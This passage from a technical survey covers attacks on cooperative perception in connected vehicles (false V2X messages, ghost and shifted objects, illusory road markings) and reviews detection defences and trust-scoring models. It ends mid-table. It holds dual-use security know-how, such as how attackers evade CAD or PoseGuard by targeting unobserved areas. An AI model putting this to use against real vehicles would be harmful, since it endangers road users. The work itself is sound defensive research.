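The experiments described so far follow the effects of an attack only as far as one victim. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) follows them through a whole traffic network. Its closed-loop framework combines a traffic simulator with a radio simulator and includes 76 configurable attack profiles in nine groups. The test scenario had 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 were attackers. Another 150 vehicles, all honest, adjusted their speed in response to the messages they received.

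The attackers falsified CAMs and hazard warnings. The simulated vehicles also sent CPMs, but no attack altered the perceived-object lists and none of the three driving functions used them. The simulations also ran with message security switched off. The results therefore concern what happens after a vehicle accepts a false message, whatever its type, and provide little evidence about CPMs in particular.

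| Falsified information | Collisions | Collisions linked to a false message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 0 |
| Position, or sudden silence | 74 | 1 |
| Speed | 105 | 17 |
| Acceleration | 62 | 3 |
| Heading and turning rate | 75 | 0 |
| Vehicle size | 66 | 0 |
| Replayed or outdated state | 61 | 0 |
| Message rate | 65 | 0 |
| False identities and ghost vehicles | 76 | 7 |
| Attacks on specific safety functions | 60 | 1 |
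| All groups together | 66 | 7 |

In the third column, a collision is linked to a false message if one of the cars was following a speed command based on that message at the time. Gaber and colleagues caution that this link does not prove the message caused the collision.

Only the increase for false speeds is clearly larger than chance variation. If collisions were independent random events, a count of 66 would vary by about eight from run to run, so chance could explain the increases of eight to ten and the decreases in four of the attack cases. Each case ran only once, with the same traffic and random seed. The 17 linked collisions account for less than half of the increase of 39 for false speeds. The rest may be due to indirect effects of changed traffic, or to chance.

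Risk can also rise while the number of collisions stays the same. With false vehicle sizes, there were as many collisions as without attacks, but encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to collision rose from 794 to 861.

In one recorded collision, a stationary car falsely reported that it was travelling at 46 m/s (166 km/h). The car behind therefore accelerated from almost standstill and hit it two seconds later at 24 km/h. An ordinary forward radar would have detected the stationary car. Nothing corrected the mistake because the researchers had disabled the simulator's own safe-speed check while a vehicle was following commands from its messages. The disabled check probably also contributed to the 66 collisions that occurred without any attack.

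In another sequence, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating. Honest car A accepted this report and began to move, and its next CAM reported the movement correctly. About a second after the false message, honest car B received A's CAM and started moving too. B acted on a true message from an honest sender, but it would not have moved without the attacker's false message.

This kind of error is especially hard to trace. Checking A's message would reveal nothing wrong, because A was moving. A provenance record that listed only sensor measurements would not help either, because the false message affected B through A's driving decision. An investigator would need A's own log to learn why A had moved.

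### A sender deceived by its own camera

An attacker can also start such a chain without sending any message. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) studied road markings that look distorted from most directions but resemble a parked car to an approaching vehicle's camera. The deceived vehicle brakes and broadcasts a genuine emergency message, so signatures and remote attestation do not detect the attack.

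In CARLA, the illusion took effect only within about 10 metres. From 7 metres or less, three of the four detectors tested classified the marking as a car every time in good conditions. Rain and darkness made the illusion less reliable but did not prevent it. At 56 km/h, a vehicle that first detects the supposed car 8 metres ahead would reach it in half a second, leaving time for little except hard braking.

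Shuvo and Hossain measured the network effects in a separate traffic and radio simulation. Vehicles within 300 metres received the emergency messages, which went out ten times a second instead of the usual once. The extra messages crowded the channel. The peak age of information, which is how old a receiver's latest data become before an update arrives, rose from 170 milliseconds to 287 with 60 vehicles and 321 with 120. A car travelling at 15 m/s would move an additional 1.8 to 2.3 metres between updates.

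The paper describes braking and congestion spreading to the surrounding traffic, but its network measurements cover only message age, and it does not count collisions among the vehicles that received the warnings. Those warnings were Basic Safety Messages rather than lists of perceived objects. If the deceived car sent a CPM instead, the false car would be listed as an ordinary object detected by a camera. A lidar would measure a flat road there, and a roadside camera on a mast would see the marking from the wrong angle for the illusion, so this false car should be easier to refute than one for which an attacker fabricates every field of the message.

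### Ordinary faults

Honest errors differ from these attacks in where they occur and how long they last. Liu and colleagues examined a detector on simulated data and found that most of its wrong boxes were more than 50 metres from the observing vehicle and that most errors disappeared quickly. Trackers handle such errors well. An attacker who wants to influence driving has to target a nearby object and keep sending false reports about it.

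Poor localisation is an exception, because it affects every object a sender reports and can last for minutes. Suppose the ego vehicle and a neighbouring car, each 1.8 metres wide, are driving side by side in lanes whose centres are 3.5 metres apart, and a third car reports the neighbour's position. If the report places the neighbour more than 1.7 metres too close to the ego vehicle, the neighbour appears to occupy part of the ego vehicle's path. This happens in about 0.03 percent of cases if the sideways error has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and in 20 percent if the standard deviation is 2 metres. The motorway simulation by Mohammadisarab and colleagues used the same two values, but it ended with the merged object list and did not include driving.

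A steady half-metre error is less harmful than the deliberate shifts of the same size described above. The attack works because the shift grows from one frame to the next, which the tracker registers as sideways movement. A constant offset does not change the estimated speed. It could still produce a brief false movement when a sender's reports first enter an existing track or drop out of it, because the merged position then jumps.

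Ordinary faults do little to stop attacks. In the 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues delayed lidar frames by 100 milliseconds half the time and added position errors of up to 0.2 metres, and the attacks worked almost as well. Dropping a tenth of all messages lowered the success rate by 10 to 20 percent, partly because some of the attacker's own messages were lost, but at least 60 percent of attacks still succeeded.

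The *SafeCoop* experiment with outdated messages, by Gao and colleagues, comes closest to measuring how a timing fault affects driving. An attacker caused the delays in that experiment, but a congested channel could deliver equally old messages.

### How close the experiments come to real roads

In these studies, all the attackers who falsified shared data were accepted participants in the network. This is realistic for someone who controls a car with valid certificates, and signatures cannot prevent such an attack. Most attacks on features also assume that the attacker knows the victim's perception network. Vehicles that share features need compatible networks, so an attacker could inspect the copy in their own car. Falsifying object lists does not require this knowledge.

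Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In 2023, preparing an attack on shared features took 89 milliseconds on a computer suitable for a car, less than the 100 milliseconds of one lidar sweep. The 2026 attack took 36 milliseconds, though on a server with a much more powerful graphics processor. The attacker also needs suitable traffic, because a small shift matters only if the right kind of target is close to the victim and covered by the attacker's own data.

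The attacked vehicles' driving software was simpler than a commercial system. In the closed-loop tests of small shifts, an adaptive cruise control reacted to the predicted paths, and the researchers acknowledge that proprietary industry systems may have defences they do not know about. They also did not test newer designs in which one neural network handles everything from perception to driving. Apollo is closer to a product, but in the 2023 tests it ran on recordings. The planner in a commercial vehicle may require more evidence before braking hard, or check a received object against the vehicle's own radar.

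The largest gap is the data format, because the small shifts were applied to neural-network features, which CPMs and SDSMs do not carry. A sender can shift a car in an object list by writing a different position, but the effect depends on how the receiver merges the lists. Suppose the ego vehicle's lidar measures a neighbouring car's position with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and a false report places the car half a metre closer with a stated standard deviation of 0.3 metres. Weighting the two positions by inverse variance moves the merged position by only 0.15 metres. If the sender claims a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, the merged position moves by 0.47 metres. A receiver that keeps only the box with the highest confidence could adopt the false position entirely.

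Gaber and colleagues report that Zhang, Ben Jemaa and Nashashibi (2024) simulated six kinds of false position and speed in CPMs sent to a car whose intersection-assistance function could brake it. These messages are closer to the ones now being standardised, but the published examples cover only intersections.

Another limitation is that none of these experiments tested false data sent by a roadside unit. The attacker was a vehicle in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues in both years and in the one by Gaber and colleagues, and the left-turn simulation had no sender. The 2023 paper states that its results extend easily to roadside units but does not test this. Mollah and colleagues warn that a compromised roadside unit could send incorrect perception data to every vehicle in its coverage area, but their study scores vulnerabilities and does not simulate driving. A 2020 study by Hadded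 and colleagues, which the 2023 paper lists among earlier work on false object messages, comes closer because it deals with roadside assistance for cars joining a motorway.

The vehicle experiments give some reason to expect that a roadside unit would be an effective attacker. When vehicles shared lidar points, attacks succeeded more often if the attacker was close to the target and honest vehicles were far from it. A unit on a signal mast is close to everything in the intersection, and the cars waiting below it often have a blocked view.

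## Checking reports against other observers

Cars waiting at the intersection with a blocked view depend on the roadside unit, but they can still check its reports. Some checks require only the message, a map and the car's own sensors, while others compare the report with what other vehicles observed.

### Checks one receiver can make alone

If the roadside unit reports the oncoming car at 15 m/s, two positions measured 0.3 seconds apart should be about 4.5 metres apart. If they are 9 metres apart, either a position or the speed is wrong. If the reported speed jumps from 15 to 20 m/s in that time, the car would have to accelerate at almost 17 m/s², more than an ordinary car's tyres allow. A map allows further checks, such as whether the car is in a lane and facing the right way. Ansari and colleagues expect speed checks that ETSI designed for cooperative awareness messages (CAMs) to work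 for objects in collective perception messages (CPMs) too.

The limits on plausible speed depend on the type of object, since 15 m/s is ordinary for a car but impossible for a pedestrian. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) describes a method that checks speed by object class and also tests whether a rise in confidence is justified. If a tracker is extending an object's path without new measurements, confidence in the object's existence should not increase, and the method moves any increase to "ignorance". A receiver of CPMs could apply this confidence check only roughly, because the measurement time given for a tracked object may be the time to which the sender predicted its position, not the time a sensor last detected it.

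Checking whether a vehicle's messages are physically plausible works even if most nearby senders are dishonest, which *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) counts as a major advantage. But these checks can miss a false report that obeys the laws of physics. *Cooperative misbehavior detection algorithm* (Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a car reports emergency braking, keeps driving, and then gradually brings its reported position back to the true one. Checks on the messages alone miss this attack because every reported value is plausible.

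The ego vehicle's own lidar provides stronger evidence. If a sender reports a car 20 metres ahead and the laser beams pass through that space and hit a wall at 40 metres, the space is empty. If the beams stop at a lorry 8 metres ahead, the lidar provides no evidence either way. In *TruPercept* (2019), the receiver selects the lidar points in a narrow field of view around the reported object's centre, and accepts the object as plausible if more than 10 percent of those points are closer than the centre. Points on the lorry count as closer, so the rule accepts an object hidden behind it.

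A receiver of raw lidar data can also test whether the sender's own points are physically consistent. In their 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues tried CARLO, a method that measures how much of a detected box the laser beams pass through. It detected 77.7 percent of the ghosts in shared lidar data, with 3.9 percent false positives. When the attacker adjusted the false points to evade this test, detection fell to 63.8 percent and false positives rose to 14.7 percent.

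Another check is whether the sender could have seen the object. Ansari and colleagues suggest comparing each object's position with the sensor area stated in the CPM. An object outside that area most likely does not exist, unless the sender is passing on another station's report. Antonopoulos and colleagues use a similar test but conclude more cautiously that if an object lies outside the sender's calculated field of view, the object's position, the sender's position or both are untrustworthy. A satellite positioning error of 2 metres can make an honestly reported pedestrian appear to have been hidden from the sender by a parked van.

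A vehicle's limited view also restricts which false reports it can detect. *Assessing Trustworthiness of V2X Messages* (Su, Jin and Song, 2024) simulated three vehicles, one of which sent collective perception messages (CPMs) containing ghost cars. If a receiver did not detect a ghost that was supposedly within 150 metres, it reported the ghost as false. To judge a more distant object false, it needed two such reports from others. No vehicle could identify a ghost that was outside every honest vehicle's range.

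The simulation treated each vehicle's view as a circle, with no lorries or buildings to block it. In the turning scene, the same rule would make the ego vehicle reject a true report of the oncoming car, because the car is well within 150 metres but the ego vehicle cannot detect it. The check is safe only if the receiver first works out which places it can see. Even then, one failed check is weak evidence against a sender. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) describes misbehaviour detection as looking for patterns of failures over time.

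### Collaborative Anomaly Detection

The 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues also proposed a defence that covers places the ego vehicle cannot see, provided another honest vehicle can. In Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), vehicles exchange maps of free, occupied and unknown space alongside their perception data:

1. Each vehicle discards lidar points that lie off the road or on the ground, and groups the rest into objects. The outline of each group becomes an occupied area.
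2. It divides its surroundings into narrow sectors. In each sector, the ground up to the nearest object is free. Everything behind that object is unknown, and so is everything more than 50 metres away.
3. It adds each object's estimated motion and broadcasts the map. Receivers use the motion to shift all the maps to the same moment.
4. The receiver looks for areas that one vehicle marks as occupied and another as free. It ignores very small conflicts, raises an alert for larger ones, and leaves the disputed areas out of the merged map. Wherever its own map covers an area, it keeps its own result.
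5. It compares the merged map with the objects that its perception software detected from everyone's data. A box on free ground suggests a ghost, and an occupied area on the road without a box suggests a removal.

An attacker can send a map that contradicts none of the others, so comparing the maps with one another is not enough. Comparing them with the final detections is harder to evade, because a false report has to change those detections to affect the victim.

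In the following example, the ego vehicle, an honest car B and an attacker share features and maps for four cells of road.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's map | Free | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Car B's map | Free | Free | Occupied | Unknown |
| Attacker's map | Free | Free | Occupied | Occupied |
| Merged map | Free | Free | Occupied | Occupied |
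| Detected from shared features | Nothing | Ghost car | Nothing | Ghost car |
| Result | Consistent | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |

Car B can see that cell 2 is empty, so the ghost there triggers an alarm. Cell 3 contains a real car that the attacker removed from the detections, and car B's map reveals the removal. Only the attacker can see cell 4, so its false map supports its ghost there. If the attacker were honest and cell 4 contained a real car, the table would show the same entries for that cell.

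Zhang and colleagues tested CAD with one attacker among three to five vehicles, on the simulated dataset Adv-OPV2V and eight scenes recorded at Mcity. In summary, they report that CAD detected 91.5 percent of attacks with a false-positive rate of about 3 percent. For individual attacks on the simulated data, CAD raised an alarm at the targeted place in only 81 to 84 percent of cases, with false-positive rates of 2.0 to 5.6 percent. For ghosts in object lists, the case closest to a false CPM, the detection rate was 80.8 percent and the false-positive rate 2.7 percent.

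Most false alarms involved real objects with badly placed boxes, and more than 80 percent of them occurred about 60 metres or more from any honest vehicle. False alarms were more common for small objects, because a slight error in the map can cover a large part of a pedestrian. Settings that caught 78 percent of false pedestrians had a false-positive rate of 14.5 percent.

CAD also depends on synchronized data. With lidar frames randomly delayed by 100 milliseconds and no correction for motion, it caught 35 percent of ghosts and 15 percent of removals at a false-positive rate below 5 percent. Shifting the maps to a common time raised these figures to 60 and 40 percent. The overall figures for removals include ordinary missed objects beyond the range of the maps, which lowers the figures even without an attack.

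In the simulated scenes, the honest vehicles' maps together covered 99.9 percent of the area within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6 percent within 30 metres. These figures are averages over scenes with at least two honest vehicles. The 4.4 percent left uncovered within 30 metres may include the stretch of road behind the lorry that matters most for a left turn.

In the recorded right-turn scene, another car could see the ghost's position and exposed the ghost when it was 15 metres from the victim. In the parking scene, the victim's own lidar registered the approaching car that the attack had removed from its detections, and CAD warned the victim 2.1 seconds before the possible collision. The whole process took 92 milliseconds on a computer suitable for a car.

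Each map takes about 10 kilobytes. At ten maps a second, a vehicle would send 800 kbit/s, about 24 times as much as it needs for CPMs with 20 objects. Eight vehicles would use 6.4 Mbit/s of a shared channel that carries 3 to 27 Mbit/s. Receivers of CPMs could instead derive coarser maps from the object lists and perception regions, but these would lack the fine detail that CAD relies on.

### Consensus and feature comparisons before 2026

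Several other defences avoid exchanging maps. With ROBOSAC (2023), the ego vehicle runs its detector on its own data, then again with data from a random subset of the other vehicles. It accepts the subset if the two results are similar enough and otherwise tries another. Suppose two of four other vehicles are attackers and the ego vehicle samples two at a time. Only one of the six possible pairs is honest, so it needs six tries on average if each draw is random. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured averages of 4.7 to 10.4 checks per frame for ROBOSAC with five vehicles, and a worst case of 46.

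MADE (2024) tests each sender separately. According to *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it measures how well the objects detected jointly with the sender match those the ego vehicle detects alone, and how well a neural network trained on ordinary data can reconstruct the difference that the sender's features make. A large error in either measure counts against the sender.

Both methods use the ego vehicle's own view as the reference. In the turning scene, an honest roadside unit that reveals the hidden car also changes the ego vehicle's result, so the receiver has to tolerate some new objects. A single ghost may fall within the same tolerance.

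LUCIA (2025) calculates how much each sender's whole feature grid differs from the others' and gives outlying senders less weight when it merges the data. CP-Guard+ (2025) also relies on distances between features. Yu and colleagues count it among the methods that train a classifier to separate honest from malicious senders, and warn that such classifiers generalise poorly to new situations. GCP (2025) adds a check on whether objects' positions and movements remain consistent over several frames, so a ghost with no believable path should stand out.

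*Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares some of these defences on Adv-OPV2V, with one attacker among three to five vehicles. The table shows the percentage of ghost attacks that each defence stopped. The paper's own attack, labelled "new attack", looks for places that no honest vehicle can see. CP-Guard, the predecessor of CP-Guard+, samples subsets much as ROBOSAC does. ROBOSAC+ is a version of ROBOSAC that also compares successive frames.

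| Defence | Earlier attack, one frame | Earlier attack, three more frames | New attack, one frame | New attack, three more frames | False-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC+ | 12.0 | 38.1 | 14.8 | 37.0 | 1.3–2.8 |
| CP-Guard | 18.1 | 24.0 | 17.2 | 26.2 | 1.1–2.5 |
| GCP | 12.2 | 42.1 | 13.0 | 42.0 | 0.9–6.1 |
| CAD | 83.5 | 100.0 | 32.0 | 63.2 | 0.8–9.1 |

All four defences stopped every instance of a cruder attack that disturbed the whole feature grid. A single well-placed ghost is much harder to detect by comparing whole scenes, because the rest of the scene still matches across observers. GCP improved considerably when the ghost stayed longer, as its design would suggest, but still missed more than half of the attacks.

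### Small shifts and PoseGuard

CAD's advantage over the other defences largely disappears when an attacker shifts the reported position of a real car instead of inventing one. In the 2026 study of small shifts, Zhang and colleagues set CAD to ignore conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres. An invented car 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 7.2 square metres of free ground. If the attacker shifts a real car of that size half a metre sideways, the false box covers only 2 square metres outside the car's true outline, so CAD ignores the conflict.

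LUCIA has a similar problem of scale. A small shift alters about 50 of the roughly 140,000 locations in the study's feature grid. The average trust score LUCIA gave the attacker fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

In the driving scenarios with shifts of at most half a metre per frame, CAD caught 5 to 13 percent of attacks, and LUCIA and MADE caught 4 to 9 percent. The researchers set every threshold to produce 5 percent false positives. A detector that raised alarms at random would catch 5 percent of attacks at that setting, so LUCIA and MADE did little better than chance. CAD did better with larger shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres in single simulated frames, where it caught the full attack 47 to 73 percent of the time.

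The researchers' own defence, PoseGuard, examines individual objects in three stages:

1. It selects objects whose predicted paths come close to the ego vehicle's planned path.
2. It compares each one's position as detected from everyone's data with its position as detected by the ego vehicle alone. If the two agree, it accepts the object.
3. For the remaining objects, it compares the senders' features only in the area around the object, so the unaffected parts of the grid cannot dilute the difference.

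PoseGuard caught 58 to 84 percent of the attacks in simulated scenarios from OPV2V, but only 49 to 53 percent in V2X-Real, a dataset recorded with real vehicles and roadside sensors. Both results are for tests with one attacker and a 5 percent false positive rate. The researchers tested only the third stage and assumed that the targeted object was relevant to safety. If a receiver checked one honestly reported object ten times a second and the errors were independent, a 5 percent rate would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average. The earlier stages should reduce the number of objects that need checking, but the results do not include their effect.

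PoseGuard mainly detects unusually strong features around the target. When the attacker used features of normal strength, PoseGuard caught only 9 to 15 percent of the attacks in single frames. This version of the attack worked less often in simulation, but it still succeeded in 58 percent of cases on real-world data, compared with 76 percent for the full attack. An attacker could therefore accept a lower success rate to evade most single-frame detection. PoseGuard also does not decide which position to use after an alarm; the researchers leave that problem to future work.

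### What shared maps reveal

The main criticism of CAD in Tao and colleagues' 2026 study is that an attacker can use its maps, which show honest vehicles where their views overlap, to find areas nobody is observing. By targeting these areas, their attack reduced CAD's success against ghosts from 83.5 to 32.0 percent, while false positives rose from 0.8 to 9.1 percent. Removals were harder to disguise because they have to target an existing car, which another observer can often see. CAD still stopped 78.2 percent of removals, down from 90.1 percent.

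The researchers use a mutual view information graph, in which each vehicle is a node and the link between two vehicles measures how much knowing one vehicle's map of free, occupied and unknown cells reduces uncertainty about the other's. This is their mutual information, I = Σ p(a,b)·log₂( p(a,b) / (p(a)·p(b)) ), where p(a,b) is the share of cells that one vehicle marks as a and the other as b. It is 1 bit for two identical maps that are half free and half occupied, and 0 if either vehicle marks every cell as unknown.

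In this study the attacker used the graph, but a receiver could use the same information to find where a report has no second observer. Two vehicles with the same blind spot or software error also produce similar maps, so a high value does not prove that a report is true.

Errors in the attacker's estimated map helped CAD more than additional honest vehicles did. CAD stopped 15.1 percent of the new ghost attacks with one honest vehicle, 32.0 percent with two and 36.2 percent with three. When 30 percent of the attacker's map was wrong, it stopped 52.1 percent. Tao and colleagues therefore suggest adding noise to the shared maps or encrypting them, but acknowledge that hiding coverage information also makes collaborative perception less accurate.

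Keeping visibility maps secret would not stop an attacker from finding areas that other vehicles cannot see. The standard collective perception message (CPM) can describe each sensor's coverage and the areas in shadow, which receivers need to tell whether an unreported object is absent or hidden. An attacker with its own lidar can also see a lorry and work out what the cars behind it cannot see.

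### Defences for settings where no vehicle is trusted

Most of these defences trust the ego vehicle's own data, but an attacker could aim false laser signals at its lidar. Yu and colleagues propose pseudo-random Bayesian inference, which uses the previous frame as the reference. If two successive frames contain A and B objects, and M objects match between them, their similarity is M / (A + B − M). In their tests, unattacked frames had a similarity of about 0.8, while attacked frames rarely exceeded 0.3.

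When the similarity drops, the receiver divides all the vehicles, including itself, into two groups and runs the detector on each group's data. If a group's result resembles the last good frame, the receiver gives every member a positive mark. The probability that a random group contains none of k attackers is about 2⁻ᵏ, so if a quarter of the checks succeed, the method estimates that there are two attackers. It then uses each vehicle's record to calculate how likely the vehicle is to be honest, and groups the most suspicious vehicles together for the next frame.

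Yu and colleagues tested the method on V2X-Sim, with five vehicles and one to four attackers. It identified every attacker, but misjudged 6 percent of honest vehicles when there were two attackers and none in the other cases. It averaged 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC.

In a test of one fusion model with two attackers, an attack reduced average precision from 80.7 to 17.0 percent, and the defence restored it to 68.9 percent. One vehicle alone reached 56.4 percent. For that model, the defence recovered 79.4 to 86.9 percent of the lost precision, depending on the attack, when averaged over two levels of required overlap. The abstract describes this range as a share of the precision before the attack, but the results section identifies it as a share of the loss.

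These results depend on the strong assumption that the first frame is correct, and the attacks in the experiment disrupted much of the scene. If two successive frames each contain 10 objects and 9 of them match, the similarity is 0.82. An attacker who adds one ghost object to the second frame lowers it to 9 / (11 + 10 − 9), or 0.75, which still looks ordinary. A gradual shift of half a metre per frame might not change the number of matches.

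The method also assumes that an attacker never passes a check, so an attacker that sends honest data in some frames could earn positive marks. The estimate takes longer to settle in larger groups. It settled within two to five frames with five vehicles, about 100 with 15, and up to 500 with 20. At ten frames a second, 100 frames take 10 seconds and 500 take 50, much longer than a left turn.

### Several attackers at once

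Several attackers can make false data look like the majority view. For example, a receiver might distrust senders whose features are, on average, far from everyone else's. Say honest vehicles' features are 1 unit from each other, attackers' features are 0.5 units from each other, and honest vehicles' features are 4 units from attackers'. With three honest vehicles and one attacker, the average distance to the others is 2 for an honest vehicle and 4 for the attacker. With three of each, the averages are 2.8 and 2.6, so the attackers look slightly more trustworthy.

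He and colleagues tested this on OPV2V with an honest ego vehicle and up to four attackers working independently. The attack altered selected parts of the feature grid while keeping the rest similar to honest data. The table gives average precision at a required overlap of 0.5. Average precision without an attack was 0.91.

| Defence | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
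| None | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| ROBOSAC | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| LUCIA | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| GLST | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

LUCIA was best against one attacker, but its performance dropped sharply against two, even though they did not coordinate. Its average trust scores were then 0.68 for honest vehicles and 0.62 for attackers, too close to tell them apart reliably. ROBOSAC did better with two attackers than with one, so its results evidently depend on more than the number of attackers.

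GLST (Global-Local Structural Trust), the researchers' own method, checks how much each sender's whole grid differs from the others, how much it differs in areas where the ego vehicle is uncertain, and whether its spatial pattern resembles the ego vehicle's. The comparison of uncertain areas makes up 50 percent of the weighting. With two attackers, trust scores averaged 0.32 for honest vehicles and 0.02 for attackers.

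GLST gradually reduces a sender's influence instead of excluding it, and He and colleagues do not report how often it wrongly flags honest senders. Average precision does not measure how often the method suppresses a correct report that only one honest vehicle could provide. With four attackers and a stricter required overlap of 0.7, GLST reached an average precision of 0.50. In calibration tests by Xu and colleagues, one vehicle alone reached 0.602 on the same dataset with the same required overlap. The detectors and test conditions may differ, but when most senders are dishonest, ignoring all of them may work just as well.

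### Overlapping views and independent observers

Agreement between observers is evidence only where their views overlap and their errors are independent. Suppose two roadside cameras each miss a pedestrian 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss the pedestrian 1 percent of the time. If half of each camera's misses are caused by fog that makes both cameras fail, both miss the pedestrian at least 5 percent of the time. A receiver that assumed independence would then underestimate the risk by a factor of at least five.

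Dishonest observers can create false agreement more easily. One car with several valid pseudonyms can appear as several witnesses, and a relayed CPM can look like a second detection. The tests above included neither case. They counted vehicles, each with its own sensors, so the results for several attackers are weak evidence about one attacker with several identities.

Reports can also conflict without an attack, for instance when a clock or a satellite position is wrong. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues in 2023, position errors of up to 0.2 metres lowered CAD's detection rate by only 3.1 percentage points. In the 2026 study's real-world data, however, the maps often conflicted even without an attack. CAD's detection rate for shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres was 21.5 percent on that data, compared with 50.3 percent in simulation with the same fusion model.

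### When only the roadside unit can see

In the turning scene, the oncoming car is in a place like cell 4 of the toy grid, where CAD cannot distinguish a true report from a ghost. CAD also cannot detect a removal there, because the roadside unit can mark the cell as free and no other observer has a measurement to contradict it.

Methods that look for outliers could lead a receiver to give the roadside unit's data less weight where it is most useful. The unit has a different viewpoint from the queuing cars and reports objects that they cannot see, so its honest data may differ most from everyone else's. PoseGuard's comparison with the ego vehicle's own detections does not help either, because the ego vehicle has not detected the hidden car.

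Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues use roadside cameras as trusted observers to check what vehicles report about themselves. They argue that the cameras are less likely to be compromised because they are stationary, calibrated and under public control. This makes them a good reference for detecting a car that falsely reports emergency braking. But if a camera is misaligned, accurate position reports from cars will look false.

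The ego vehicle can still check part of the roadside unit's work. The unit's object list should include the ego vehicle, at roughly the position the vehicle has calculated for itself. The vehicle can also compare the unit's reports of other cars that both can see. These checks can reveal a calibration or clock fault that affects the whole scene, but they won't catch an attacker who reports 12 visible objects correctly and leaves out the one hidden car.

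Confirmation that the oncoming car exists has to come from another source. If the car has a V2X radio, its own CAMs can confirm its presence, although most cars and nearly all pedestrians lack one. The operator could also install a second sensor on another mast. To be independent, that sensor would need its own computer and signing key, since an attacker who controls a shared computer can falsify the data from both sensors. Using detectors from different makers would also make it less likely that both miss the same object.

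Otherwise, the ego vehicle can confirm the report only when the oncoming car emerges from behind the lorry. That is too late to help it decide whether to wait or turn, but it can still use the result to judge how reliable the roadside unit's next report will be.

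## Trust scores built up over time

Once the ego vehicle can see past the lorry, it learns whether the roadside unit's report of an oncoming car was true. One such result is weak evidence, but a receiver that stores hundreds of them can estimate how far to rely on the unit's next report. The receiver needs a trust score for each sender, which applies to everything that sender transmits, and a separate score for each report, which draws on every sender that should have seen the reported object.

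The two scores can differ widely. A car with a poor record can be right about a pedestrian. Shahariar and Phillips (2025) warn in *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* that a trusted sender can lie in any situation.

### Counting confirmed and contradicted reports

The Beta model assumes that a sender has some fixed but unknown probability of being right. The receiver describes what it knows about that probability with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. It starts from a prior such as α = β = 1, which treats every probability as equally likely. Each report that a map, a sensor or another observer confirms adds 1 to α, and each contradicted report adds 1 to β. The trust score is the mean:

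T = α / (α + β)

An unknown sender starts at α = 1 and β = 1, so nine confirmed reports and one contradicted report give it a trust score of 10/12, or 0.83. With 90 confirmed and 10 contradicted reports, the score is 0.89, and its standard deviation falls from 0.10 to 0.03. The starting values matter most when a sender has few reports. A single contradiction lowers an unknown sender's score from 0.50 to 0.33, but a roadside unit that starts at α = 9 and β = 1 falls only from 0.90 to 0.82.

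Because a camera can come loose and an attacker can take over an honest sender, old results should count for less. One way to forget them is to move both numbers a small step back towards the prior at each update:

α_new = (1 − ω)·α_old + ω·α₀

β follows the same rule. If ω is 0.01 and the receiver updates ten times a second, half of the old evidence is gone after seven seconds.

The model also assumes that the results are independent. If a roadside unit reports the same parked car in 200 messages over 20 seconds, those messages are closer to one result than to 200, so counting every message makes the score look far more certain than it is.

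### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A score of 0.5 can describe a sender with no history or one that was wrong in 50 of 100 reports. Subjective logic separates the two cases. As Song and Barber (2026), in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks*, explain, it represents trust as an opinion made up of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. The three add up to 1. A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability that the receiver would assume without any evidence. The opinion corresponds to the probability

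P = b + a·u

*PaTAS* (2025), a paper on trust in neural networks, gives a rule for turning r confirmed and s contradicted reports into an opinion:

(b, d, u) = (r, s, W) / (r + s + W)

The constant W is the weight of the prior. *CRiDiT* (2026), a paper on people's trust in AI systems, sets it to 2. With that value and a base rate of 0.5, the probability equals the Beta score for a prior of α = β = 1. A sender with no history has the opinion (0, 0, 1), while one with 50 confirmed and 50 contradicted reports has (0.49, 0.49, 0.02).

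The receiver can combine its opinion of a sender with the sender's opinion about an object. Suppose the ego vehicle's opinion of the roadside unit is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and the unit's opinion that a car is approaching is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Discounting works as follows:

- The new belief is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- The new disbelief is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07.
- The new uncertainty is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37.

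At a base rate of 0.5, the probability of an oncoming car is 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.37, or 0.745. With full trust in the unit, its report would have given 0.85. Another version of the rule multiplies by the probability that the sender is trustworthy (0.8) instead of the belief (0.7), which gives 0.78.

Distrust of the sender increases the uncertainty but leaves the disbelief small, which is sensible because a known liar's report of a car is not evidence that the road is empty. If the ego vehicle distrusted the unit completely, the opinion would become (0, 0, 1) and the probability would equal the base rate. The base rate therefore has a large effect on doubtful reports. At a base rate of 0.1, the same discounted report gives a probability of 0.60.

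### Fusing several opinions

If two senders observed the car independently, cumulative fusion combines their discounted opinions:

k = u₁ + u₂ − u₁·u₂

b = (b₁·u₂ + b₂·u₁) / k

u = u₁·u₂ / k

The formula multiplies each sender's belief by the other's uncertainty, so the more certain opinion counts for more. Disbelief follows the same formula. In the following example, a van that the ego vehicle first encountered only a few seconds earlier also reports the car, and then a second car with a clear view reports an empty road.

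| Opinion that a car is approaching | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
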